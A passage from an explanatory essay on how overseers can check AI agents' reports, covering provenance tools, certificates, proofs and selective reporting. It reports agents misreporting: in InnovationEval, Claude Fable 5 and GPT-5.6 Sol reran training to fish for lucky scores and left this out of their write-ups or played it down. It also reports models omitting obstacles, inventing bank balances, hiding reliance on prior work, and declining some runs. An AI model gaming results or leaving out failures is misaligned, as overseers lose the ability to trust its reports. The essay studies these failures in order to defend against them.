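- For six, neighbouring values had labels that fitted equally well, as happens in a large grid of similar results.
- For 18, another entry scored higher than the right one.

Certification has limits too, because it only connects a number to a recorded result, which may come from a flawed experiment or be the best of many attempts.

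The checker certified on average 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The figure for Astra comes from only four papers, because the checker could not process many of the largest submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper, so Claude may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they read only 14 of Claude's uncertified numbers.

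The pass rate of 21 out of 135 also depends on the judge. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same instructions and criteria. The original judge had passed six of these. Claude passed 12, made up of five of those six and seven that the original judge had failed. Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper again, so chance explains little of the difference.

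Both judges come from companies whose agents were tested. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra overall, and most of all towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to tell whether this reflects favouritism. The two judges also ran in different software. Both found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents. Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so it isn't known which judge was closer to the truth.

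### Links that a model draws afterwards

The checker works on single numbers. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and draws a graph of the whole session in three linked layers. A reviewer can start from any claim and follow the links back to the files, actions and checks behind it.

| Part of the graph | What it contains | How LEDGER produces it |
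|---|---|---|
| Trace Records | Messages, tool calls and their results | A fixed program parses the session's transcript |
| Evidence Nodes | Single pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and files | A model groups the records |
| Workflow Nodes | Phases of the task, such as inspecting data or checking a result | A model groups the Evidence Nodes |
| Links | Relations such as "uses", "produces", "checked_by" and "supports" | A model chooses them |

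For the payments report, a count *uses* `payments-april.csv` and *produces* the number 7, which *supports* the sentence about May. The first two links describe what happened, but the third is wrong because a count for April can't support a claim about May. A model could easily draw it anyway, for the same reason the agent wrote the sentence. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and they keep the original records available next to the graph. A "supports" link is best read as a suggestion about where to look.

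In one of LEDGER's two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to the NetworkX software library, and the function passed its first tests. The agent then checked how the library handles missing points on a route, added a safeguard, and ran a second set of tests. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final message, but the graph showed which tests covered the original function and which covered the safeguard. The case studies do not measure how often LEDGER's links are right or whether reviewers find more errors with it.

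*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs links from ordinary logs and keeps three types separate, which makes the guesswork easier to see. If a later command names `payments-april.csv`, the system records an exact link. If the command only contains similar words or values, it records a possible link. A model can then propose changes, and the system rejects any that break its rules, such as a link in which a step uses a file before the file existed. An overseer can confirm an exact link with a text search, but this establishes only that the command named the file. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 links in ten sessions by hand to test the system, but have not yet reported a full evaluation.

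### Recording the source with the claim

An overseer could reconstruct an agent's evidence more easily if the agent recorded the source of each claim as it wrote it. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every claim its own log entry, with a reference to the exact field and value it relies on. In its example, a paper reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment's log shows a smaller gain. A checking program compares the two values, marks the claim "unsupported" and records the reason. A reviewer could then list all the unsupported claims without reading the rest of the log.

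An entry for the payments report might look like this:

```
claim:   7 payments failed
period:  May
source:  payments-april.csv
filter:  status = failed
value:   7
```

The mismatch between the second and third lines is easy to see, and a program could catch it by comparing the period with the dates in the file. Yin and colleagues present a design but have not tested such a checker.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four ways to measure how easily someone can audit a research report. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path to a source, and provenance soundness is the share of cited sources that support their claims. The other two are the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses and the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

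Suppose a report makes ten claims and cites one source each for eight of them. Six of those sources support their claims. Coverage, the share of claims with a source, is 80%, and soundness, the share of cited sources that support their claims, is 75%. An agent could raise coverage to 100% by attaching a file to every claim, even a file about April to a claim about May, so coverage means little without soundness. But soundness is much harder to measure, because someone has to judge whether each source supports its claim.

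### Inserting values from the results

A retyped number loses its connection to the file it came from. Software can preserve the connection by copying the value directly into the report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this would remove most of the misattributions they found, but they did not test it. They also mention that agents in the benchmark frequently inserted calculated values automatically, so copying the number may not be enough.

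Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, tested a stricter approach called claim-locked reporting. Before a model writes anything, a program turns the finished statistical results into a list of permitted claims. Each claim has a source, its numbers, a direction (such as "increased") and a limit on how strongly the report may state it. A program prints the numbers, and the model writes only the text that connects them.

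Locked claims are most usefully compared with a template in which a program also prints the numbers but the model chooses which results fill the blanks. When the researchers generated reports on the same brain-scan results several times, the numbers in different reports overlapped by 61.1% on average with the template and 98.5% with locked claims. In reports on clinical trials, human reviewers found that the template version reversed the direction of the result in 17 of the 119 cases where they could tell (14.3%), and the locked version in none of 116. The locked version copies the direction from its input, so it should get this right. The template's error rate is more informative because it shows how often a report can get the direction wrong even when a program prints the numbers.

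Locking can also keep a number together with its qualifications. In one group of participants, 10,041 brain connections differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index, only eight did. A template could print 10,041 correctly and omit the adjustment, whereas the locked claim contains both numbers and requires cautious wording.

For the payments, a program could fill in this sentence:

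```
{failed} of {total} payments failed in {month}.
```

The label in a claim has to come from the same source as the number. If the program takes all three values from the same file, including the month from the payment dates, April's file will produce "7 of 200 payments failed in April." The company asked about May, so it will notice the wrong month. If the agent types the month itself, the sentence can again say May when the numbers are from April, even though a program inserted the 7.

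Fan and colleagues point out that their method passes on any error in the results it starts from, just as a signed receipt preserves a tool's wrong answer.

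## Results that can be checked without trusting the record

Suppose an agent reports that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors is hard, but checking them takes one line of Python:

```
python3 -c "print(193707721 * 761838257287 == 2**67 - 1)"
```

The command prints `True`. A spreadsheet is a poor choice for this check because most keep only about 15 digits and would round the product. The multiplication gives the same result whether the agent searched for the factors, copied them from a book or guessed them, and even if its log is missing or forged.

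The two factors are a certificate, an object that lets anyone check a result from scratch, however it was found. The argument's first premise, that the record is a true copy of what the tools returned, is unnecessary for any result that has a certificate.

The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole published these factors in 1903. In a popular story, he presented them by silently working through the multiplication, and later said that finding them had taken "three years of Sundays". The story comes from Eric Temple Bell, and *Hunting Prime Numbers* warns that historians distrust most of Bell's accounts. The published version of Cole's talk also contains much more than the multiplication. Anyone can still check the result by multiplying the factors, even though historians may never settle what happened at the meeting.

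### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that produce a certificate, or witness, with every answer. A certifying program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* and a witness *w*. A separate program, the checker, accepts (*x*, *y*, *w*) only if *w* proves that *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the function the certifying program should compute. In the example above, *x* is 2⁶⁷ − 1, *y* is "not prime", *w* is the pair of factors, and the checker multiplies them.

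Some claims that a thing is impossible also have short certificates. Suppose a manager asks an agent to divide 20 employees between an early and a late shift, and gives it a list of pairs who can't work together. If the agent finds a way to do it, the manager can go through the list and confirm that each pair is on different shifts. If the agent reports that there is no way to do it, the manager might expect to have to try all 2²⁰ arrangements, which is more than a million. But the agent can point to five entries on the list:

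- Ana can't work with Ben.
- Ben can't work with Carla.
- Carla can't work with Dev.
- Dev can't work with Ela.
- Ela can't work with Ana.

If Ana works early, Ben has to work late, Carla early, Dev late and Ela early. That puts Ela on the same shift as Ana. Starting Ana on the late shift leads to the same problem, and so does any ring with an odd number of people. The other 15 employees make no difference.

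A small change to a standard method produces this certificate. The program puts one person on the early shift, puts everyone who conflicts with that person on the late shift, and continues in the same way, noting for each person whose placement determined theirs. If two people who conflict end up on the same shift, the program follows its notes back from both of them to find the ring. Whenever no arrangement exists, the list contains such a ring, so the program can always produce a certificate. The manager can check the five entries without knowing this.

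McConnell and colleagues insist that the user should be able to understand why the witness proves the answer. A simple checker is not enough, because a user who runs it without understanding it has to trust whoever wrote it. If the checker rejects a result, either the answer or the witness is wrong, and the user has to find the right answer another way.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including some for finding shortest routes. They also proved that every deterministic program has a weakly certifying version, whose witness shows that either the output is right or the input broke the program's requirements, but not which. However, this construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct. For many practical problems, nobody has found a natural certificate.

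A company can keep its method secret and publish only the checker, as Mehlhorn points out in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*. This could suit an AI company that wants to let outsiders check its results without releasing the model.

The checker still needs the right input. If the agent had downloaded the list of conflicts from a staff database and the download had left out a pair, an arrangement could pass the check and still put those two people together. The manager wrote the list, which avoids this problem. The count of seven failed payments still depends on the record, because its input is the stored payment file.

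### Where the curve seeds came from

In October 2026, a certificate resolved a dispute about cryptography that had lasted for years. Many websites and other systems use elliptic curves to create digital signatures. As Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the curves in question have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a large prime number and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. As far as cryptographers know, almost any value of *b* gives a secure curve, but someone could in principle choose a value that makes the encryption weaker.

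The US standards agency NIST published its curves in 2000. Each *b* came from hashing a 160-bit number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them. The hash function prevented the NSA from choosing *b* directly, but the agency could have tried seeds until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. This worry was reasonable because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

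Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, recalled that the seeds were hashes of a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He couldn't remember the exact words. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find them.

Solinas had misremembered. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the seeds came from timestamps. Owen's *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude guessed that the NSA's software had used a random number generator from the 1990s. Claude then noticed that in some seeds every 32-bit block began with a zero, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 times. One common generator of the period produces this pattern. Claude worked backwards from the seeds to the numbers that had started the generator and found that they were clock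 readings.

Anthropic published the clock readings, the position of each seed in the generator's output, and some short Python code. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the certificate amounts to two numbers:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting number, in seconds since the beginning of 1970 | 871696354 (16 August 1997, 01:52:34 UTC) |
| Position of the seed | 1,842nd |

To check it, a programmer starts the generator, `drand48`, with the first number and splits its output into groups of 20 bytes. The 1,842nd group should be the seed that NIST published, which begins C49D3608.

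In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes reimplementing the procedure in another programming language, Go. This was a better test than running Anthropic's code, which could have printed the published seeds without computing them. His version also tested whether each group of bytes would produce a valid curve. It regenerated all ten seeds Anthropic had traced for this family of curves.

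A short calculation shows why the match can't be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the ten seeds came after the 7,026th position. Someone who tried every second of both years up to that position would generate about 4.4 × 10¹¹ candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance of matching a particular one by accident is about

4.4 × 10¹¹ / 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

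Even if Claude had tried a billion other generators first, the chance would still be negligible.

Valsorda relied on NIST's published seeds, the public definition of `drand48`, and his own program and computer. He did not have to trust Claude's reasoning, Anthropic's account of the search or Solinas's memory, and nobody needed the NSA's records from 1997.

The certificate proves how to regenerate the seeds, but it doesn't explain every choice behind them. Valsorda's program found 21 seeds that would have produced acceptable curves, but the NSA used only ten. In the P-256 run, for example, the 876th group would also have worked. He considered several explanations, including a bug in the original software, but none fitted well.

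The NSA could therefore still have chosen among a few seeds, or picked a convenient time to start the generator. Valsorda calculated that even if the NSA could use any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. The backdoor technique that had worried some cryptographers relied on 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. This is a strong argument against a backdoor, but it is an inference from the certificate that the Go program did not check.

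Anthropic's dates for four seeds for a less common type of curve also involve some interpretation. The seeds come from starting numbers that correspond to February 1984. Doubling those numbers gives 17 April 1998, so Anthropic suggests, as Owen reports, that the NSA's program had halved the clock reading. The starting numbers regenerate the seeds whether or not that is right.

### Machine-checked proofs

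A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but a long one can take experts months to check. Proof assistants such as Lean make this faster. A person or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic from the definitions and earlier steps. McConnell and colleagues mention that people have produced computer-checked proofs of results as difficult as the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours.

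If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. A human still has to confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. For example, suppose a company asks an agent to prove that its software can never overdraw a customer's account, and the agent returns this Lean proof:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - payment := Nat.zero_le _
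```

Lean accepts the theorem, but it would be true of any software. `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards, and Lean's subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so a balance of 20 minus a payment of 50 is 0. If the agent had used `Int`, which includes negative numbers, the result would have been −30 and the theorem would have been false.

A statement can also be true but useless because its conditions never occur. "Every customer with a negative number of payments has a positive balance" is true because there are no such customers. Similarly, the agent might have defined "overdrawn" so that no account could meet the definition. The overseer can ignore thousands of lines of proof but has to read the statement and every unfamiliar definition it uses. Lean also allows the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof. It gives a warning when this happens, and the command `#print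 axioms never_overdrawn` lists everything the theorem assumes without proof.

An overseer can avoid many of these problems by having someone write the formal statement before the agent starts work. Proof-carrying code, an older method for running software from strangers, has a similar rule. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system that publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only its own part of memory. Anyone who supplies a program must attach a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program.

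Checking a safety proof requires no cryptography or outside authority, as Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The overseer doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the proof, whereas a signed receipt is only as trustworthy as whoever holds the key. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof is no longer valid for it or the altered program still obeys the policy. The proof covers only what the policy specifies, so a program that obeys a memory policy could still miscount the failed payments.

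### A flaw and the input that triggers it

An agent that finds a software flaw can often supply an input that triggers it. The software's maintainer can then try the input on their own copy, without reading the agent's account of how it found the flaw.

The `awk` command that counted six failed payments instead of seven has a test case one line long:

```
P-0131,2026-11-30,"1,250.00",FAILED,
```

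The command prints 0 when run on a file that contains only this line, but the correct answer is 1. The cause is the comma in the amount, which is much easier to spot in a single line than it would have been in the original file of 200 payments.

An agent can find the line by repeated halving. It cuts the file in two, counts the failures in each half with both the command and a spreadsheet, and keeps a half where the two counts disagree. Eight rounds reduce 200 lines to one. Some flaws appear only when two or more lines are together. The agent then has to remove smaller pieces and check after each removal that the flaw still occurs.

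The agent should also state the software's version, the result it expected and why. A crash usually needs no explanation, but the miscount does, because `awk` did what its manual describes and the flaw is in the command somebody wrote with it. A maintainer should check that the input reaches the software in the normal way, because an agent could make a function fail by calling it directly with a value that the rest of the program never allows through. A test case for a security flaw may do damage, so the maintainer should run it in a container or on a spare machine.

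McConnell and colleagues describe how a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, convinced its developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, that such libraries should use certifying algorithms. The faulty program tests whether a given network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. If such a program wrongly answers no, one drawing without crossings proves it wrong. A certifying version returns such a drawing when it answers yes, and evidence that none exists when it answers no.

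### When there is no short certificate

A single input can prove that a program has a flaw, but not that it has none. An overseer can check a claim that something doesn't exist by repeating the whole search, if the search is small enough. For example, a computer can confirm in less than a second that 761,838,257,287 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 872,833, because if it weren't prime, at least one of those numbers would divide it evenly. But a program that accepts 20 characters of ordinary English text has about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible inputs, which is too many to test. McConnell and colleagues make the general point that testing can't show the absence of bugs.

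"No flaw was found" is a weaker claim than "there is no flaw", and its value depends on how hard the agent looked. The agent can give the overseer a log of every input it tried, to run again, and report how much of the code those inputs reached. Neither shows that the agent would have recognised a flaw. The overseer can test that by planting flaws and checking whether the agent finds them. If it finds only four of ten, its failure to find any other flaws is weak evidence that there are none.

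A second, independent search gives another estimate. Suppose one agent finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second agent found half of the first agent's flaws (6 out of 12). If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Between them, the agents found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all the flaws are equally easy to find. Two agents built on the same model will probably miss the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If neither agent finds anything, the formula gives no estimate.

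"I read every file" is a claim about what the agent did, so a certificate can't replace the record. The hash of a file doesn't prove that the agent read it, since a hash utility can compute one without passing any text to the model. An agent that correctly quotes a randomly chosen line shows that it can open the file now, but it may not have opened it before writing its report. The best available evidence is the coverage that ordinary software measures from the saved tool outputs, as in OverclaimBench, and it is only as reliable as those outputs.

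Whether an agent can give a certificate that its option was the best depends on how precisely someone has defined the problem. Suppose an agent plans a day's deliveries and reports that at most nine of the company's ten drivers can work at once. It can point out that three of the drivers are licensed for only the same two vans, so one of the three must always stay behind. If its plan uses the other nine, this proves that no plan can use more drivers. McConnell and colleagues give a certificate for a related problem, pairing up as many members of a group as possible when only some pairs are allowed.

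Sometimes the agent can prove only that an option is close to the best. If its route is 1,040 kilometres long and it can prove that no route is shorter than 1,000, its route is at most 4% longer than the shortest one. The overseer can then decide whether saving up to 40 kilometres is worth another search.

Choosing a supplier is harder to check, because the agent can't list every company that might have made an offer, and people may disagree about how to weigh price against reliability. The overseer can fix the criteria in advance and ask for the raw quotes from every supplier the agent considered. Someone else can also search without seeing the agent's choice. One better offer would prove the agent wrong, while finding none would support its choice, though much less if both searches relied on the same price-comparison site.

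## How fully reproducible evidence can still mislead

The company took 1,000 payments in one day, and 100 of them failed, but the payments agent's export contains only 200 of those payments. The agent concludes that 3.5% of the day's payments failed. The overseer's checks all pass: the search for "failed" prints 7, the file has 200 lines, the hash matches, and the report links to the export for the right day. Because 3.5% is about normal, the company does nothing.

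The payment service returns at most 200 payments per request, starting with the earliest, and the agent made only one request. A faulty software update at 10 a.m. caused most of the failures, so the first 200 payments contain few of them. The overseer can re-derive both numbers, but the conclusion is still wrong by a factor of almost three. The argument's fourth premise, that the reported observations are the relevant ones and support the conclusion, is false.

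Many services include a note in each response, such as `"total": 1000, "has_more": true`. If the client saved the whole response, the overseer can find the problem by reading that line. If it saved only the list of payments, the only remaining hint is that 200 is a suspiciously round number.

"Seven of 200 payments failed" could mislead the overseer for several other reasons, and the search would print 7 every time.

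| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Selected results | The agent downloaded all five batches, which contained 7, 18, 22, 25 and 28 failures, and reported only the first. |
| Omitted obstacle | The agent requested the second batch, got an error and didn't mention it. |
| Unsuitable measurement | The agent counted payments the bank had rejected at once, but the bank accepted others and returned them days later. |
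| Wrong or altered source | A bug in the payment service had marked failed payments as "paid" before the agent downloaded the list. |

The agent that mistook the first batch for the whole day measured only the early morning, so its measurement was unsuitable. The agent was honest, and an honest agent can cause any of these failures.

### The best of 20 runs

Selective reporting can produce an impressive result by chance alone. Training a language model involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so the same method gets a slightly different score each time. Suppose a method scores 70% on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 percentage points, and an agent runs it 20 times and reports the best score.

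If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of *n* runs lies on average this many standard deviations above the mean:

∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*, taken over all values of *x*.

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a run scores below *x*. A run that scores *x* is the best only if the other *n* − 1 runs all score lower, and the chance of that is Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹. We multiply by *n* because any of the runs could be the best.

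| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0% |

If the agent reports the best of 20 runs, its score will be about 73.7%, which a single run would exceed only about 3% of the time. If it compares this score with one run of an older method that is exactly as good, the new method will score higher about 95% of the time. This is because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, and 20 of them are runs of the new method, which gives a probability of 20/21.

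Suppose an experiment scores 70% on average, and an agent runs it with 20 different seeds but reports only the best run. The score is in that run's stored output, and anyone who repeats the run with the same seed in a deterministic environment will get it again. The score is still misleading because the report leaves out the other 19 runs. A run with a new seed is a much better test, because it will score 70% on average and has only about a 1 in 21 chance of beating the reported best.

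Choosing the best of several runs can be sensible. If the 20 runs used different methods, the top-scoring method is probably better than average as well as lucky, and a company that needs one method should use it. But the company should run a fresh test to estimate how good the method is, because the score that led to its selection is too high on average.

### Reruns in InnovationEval

Two leading models relied on this kind of luck in a test that Epoch AI, a research organisation, published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which measures whether agents can discover new machine-learning techniques by themselves. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the processors developers use to train models, and no internet access. Each agent had to invent a training technique that would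 beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

Neither agent came close. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a high score by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it claimed an improvement that its technique had not produced, and mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

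Both write-ups also described the agents' techniques at length, although the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score in the test by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" while it worked, but did not mention that its method was based on existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol were not directly untrue, and they are unsure how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

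An overseer who looked up only the reported scores would probably have found them in the logs. The reruns were in the logs too, and a fixed program could have found them by listing runs that differed only in their seed. These early findings show that two of the strongest models of mid-2026 could select results, recognise the effect and leave it out of the report. They come from a single research task, so they don't show how often agents do this elsewhere.

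### Obstacles missing from the report

An agent can also mislead its overseer by leaving out something that went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests both models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests, the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights from the system card (OpenAI's description of the models' tests and risks) reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

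Training had seemed to be reducing such omissions. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a simple test in which a model is given a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6.2 results suggest that a newer model can lose some of this kind of progress, though the tests may not be directly comparable.

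Omitting an obstacle is different from making up bank balances, as models did when their tools failed. If an agent can't open one of ten files and accurately summarises the other nine without mentioning the failure, the overseer can confirm every sentence of the summary. The missing file matters only because the reader will assume that the summary covers all ten.

The record makes some obstacles easy to find. If the client saves each tool result as a separate file in a folder called `outputs`, this command lists every result that contains the word "error":

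```
grep -il error outputs/*
```

The overseer can then check whether the report mentions each problem. Agents run into errors all the time and fix most of them, so a long list doesn't mean the report is bad. The important errors are those that no later successful call resolved. The search will miss obstacles that don't look like errors, such as an expected file absent from a folder listing. It would also miss the limit of 200 payments, because the service worked as its developers intended.

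### When silence counts as bad news

If the overseer assumed the worst about anything missing from a report, an agent would gain nothing by leaving out bad results. Economists have worked out when this assumption makes sense. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know their product's quality and can either prove it or keep quiet, but can't lie.

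The same reasoning applies to an agent that has tested a piece of software and wants its overseer to think well of the software. The test gives a score from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. The agent can show the stored result or say nothing, but it can't forge a result.

1. If agents never showed their results, the overseer would guess 50, the average score.
2. An agent that scored more than 50 would then do better by showing its result. Silence would now mean a score below 50, so the overseer would guess 25.
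3. An agent that scored more than 25 would now show its result too, and the overseer's guess for the silent ones would fall to 12.5.

The guess keeps halving until only an agent with a score of 0 has no reason to speak. Economists call this unravelling. The overseer learns almost everything without demanding it, because every agent benefits from distinguishing itself from those that did worse.

Unravelling depends on the overseer knowing that the agent has a result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) considered company managers who sometimes have news and investors who can't tell when they do. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for a manager with no news.

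Suppose agents run the test in only 75 of every 100 tasks and run out of time in the other 25. The overseer can't tell which tasks are which. If *q* is the chance that a result exists, agents will hide every score below

100 × √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

With *q* = 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the threshold is about 33. The 100 tasks then divide up as follows:

| Tasks | Has the agent run the test? | What it reports | Average score |
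|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes, and it scored above 33 | The result | 67 |
| 25 | Yes, and it scored below 33 | Nothing | 17 |
| 25 | No | Nothing | 50, if it had run the test |

Suppose agents run a test in 75 of 100 tasks, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the overseer can't tell whether a silent agent ran the test. The overseer hears nothing in 50 tasks. In 25 of them no test was run, and the expected score is 50. In the other 25 the agent hid a low score, and those scores average about 17. The overseer's best guess for a silent task is the average across all 50, about 33. An agent that scored 20 benefits from staying silent, while one that scored 40 benefits from reporting it. No agent has to say anything false, and the overseer is right on average but can't identify the 25 bad results. If agents ran the test in 99 of every 100 tasks, they would hide only scores below about 9.

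A complete list of runs turns Dye's situation back into the one Grossman and Milgrom describe. An overseer with the list can see that the test ran and that the report doesn't mention it. If the record also contains the raw output, the overseer can read it instead of guessing. If the company has kept only a hash of the output for privacy reasons, the overseer can reasonably assume the worst to persuade the agent's operator to produce the file.

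Without the list, the overseer can't tell whether a missing result means that the test went badly or that it never ran. Similarly, a reported score of 73.7% is a fair estimate of the method's average if it came from one run. If it was the best of 20 runs, the overseer should subtract 1.87 standard deviations to estimate the average, but can't do this without knowing how many runs there were.

The theory also assumes that the overseer notices when the agent leaves something out, and that the agent expects this. Neither is certain with AI agents. A busy person reading a short report may not think about what is missing, and a model may omit a failed run out of habit rather than strategy. Publishing a list of runs won't make agents disclose more if nobody compares the list with the reports.

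### Naming the required results in advance

The simplest way to stop an agent from leaving out a result is to tell it beforehand that the report must include it. The payments company could have asked how many payments the service held for that day, how many the agent examined, and how many of those failed. The agent would then have had to look up the total of 1,000, and the gap between that and the number it examined would have been obvious.

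The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes DREAMS, a system that runs simulations of materials. A supervisor names in advance the results that a report must claim. Each claim has to cite a stored tool result by its reference number, and only a tool call can create such a result. A person can also mark simulation settings as sensitive if they strongly affect the answer. The agent then has to cite the earlier result from which it took each of these settings, and software checks that the cited result exists and contains the same value.

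Next, a language model acts as a judge and considers whether each source makes sense. It should reject a setting that cites a test of some other setting, for example, even if the values happen to match. The team tried five models as judges on 145 realistic cases, of which 62 were legitimate and 83 were deliberate fakes. Each model judged every case three times, and the majority verdict counted. The university gives these error counts for three of the models:

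| Judge | Fakes approved, out of 83 | Legitimate results flagged, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 |

The university is still developing DREAMS, and the team also used these cases to decide which changes to the judge's instructions to keep, so new fakes might fool the judge more often. The kinds of fake the team describes all include a value or justification, such as an invented number that the agent passed through a calculator to make it look like a tool result. The error counts therefore don't measure how well DREAMS prevents omissions.

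Requiring an agent to report a named result ensures that the result appears in the report, but the agent can still choose which run it comes from. An agent required to report the spacing between atoms in lithium could run the simulation 20 times and cite the run closest to the published value. The requirement should therefore specify how many runs to make and how to combine their results. Also, people can name only the results they already expect to matter. If the company hadn't known that the service limited its responses, it might not have thought to ask for the total.

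### Listing every run

A complete run list covers results that nobody thought to ask for. It should include runs that crashed, timed out or never started, along with the reason for each. *Agentic Optimization* (2026), which tested language models that choose and configure algorithms for engineering problems, gives a good small-scale example. The researchers wanted ten runs with Claude on one version of a task to design molecules that bind to a protein, but only five finished despite repeated attempts. The paper reports all five and explains that Claude refused the rest. It also reports that Gemini refused every run of the task.

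Readers can therefore rule out that the researchers ran the test ten times and kept the best five, but they can't know what the five unfinished runs would have scored. The missing scores matter little if the refusals were unrelated to how well a run was going. But if poor runs are more likely to crash, the finished runs will make the method look better than it is, even when the researchers report every one of them.

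Companies may announce a test score without disclosing how many times they ran the test. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed one of the model's published coding scores from 57.7% to 57.9%. Fortune (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have run the test again, and calls the difference negligible. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card gave barely any details about an internal test of how often the model makes things up, not even the number of questions.

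The change in the coding score may have been innocent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who explains that scores routinely shift just before a launch because the model version, settings and grading are still changing. Chen wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. This would be easy, and readers would learn more from it than from the revised number alone, but it wouldn't cover results that a company discarded before publishing anything.

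For an agent, the client can compile the list from its receipts if every run goes through the client. Someone still has to decide which runs belong together. An agent might label its 19 worst runs "debugging", and some of them might really have been attempts to fix a bug. An overseer can check whether each label came before or after the score, and look more closely at runs that were labeled "debugging" only after they scored badly.

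### Fixing the analysis beforehand

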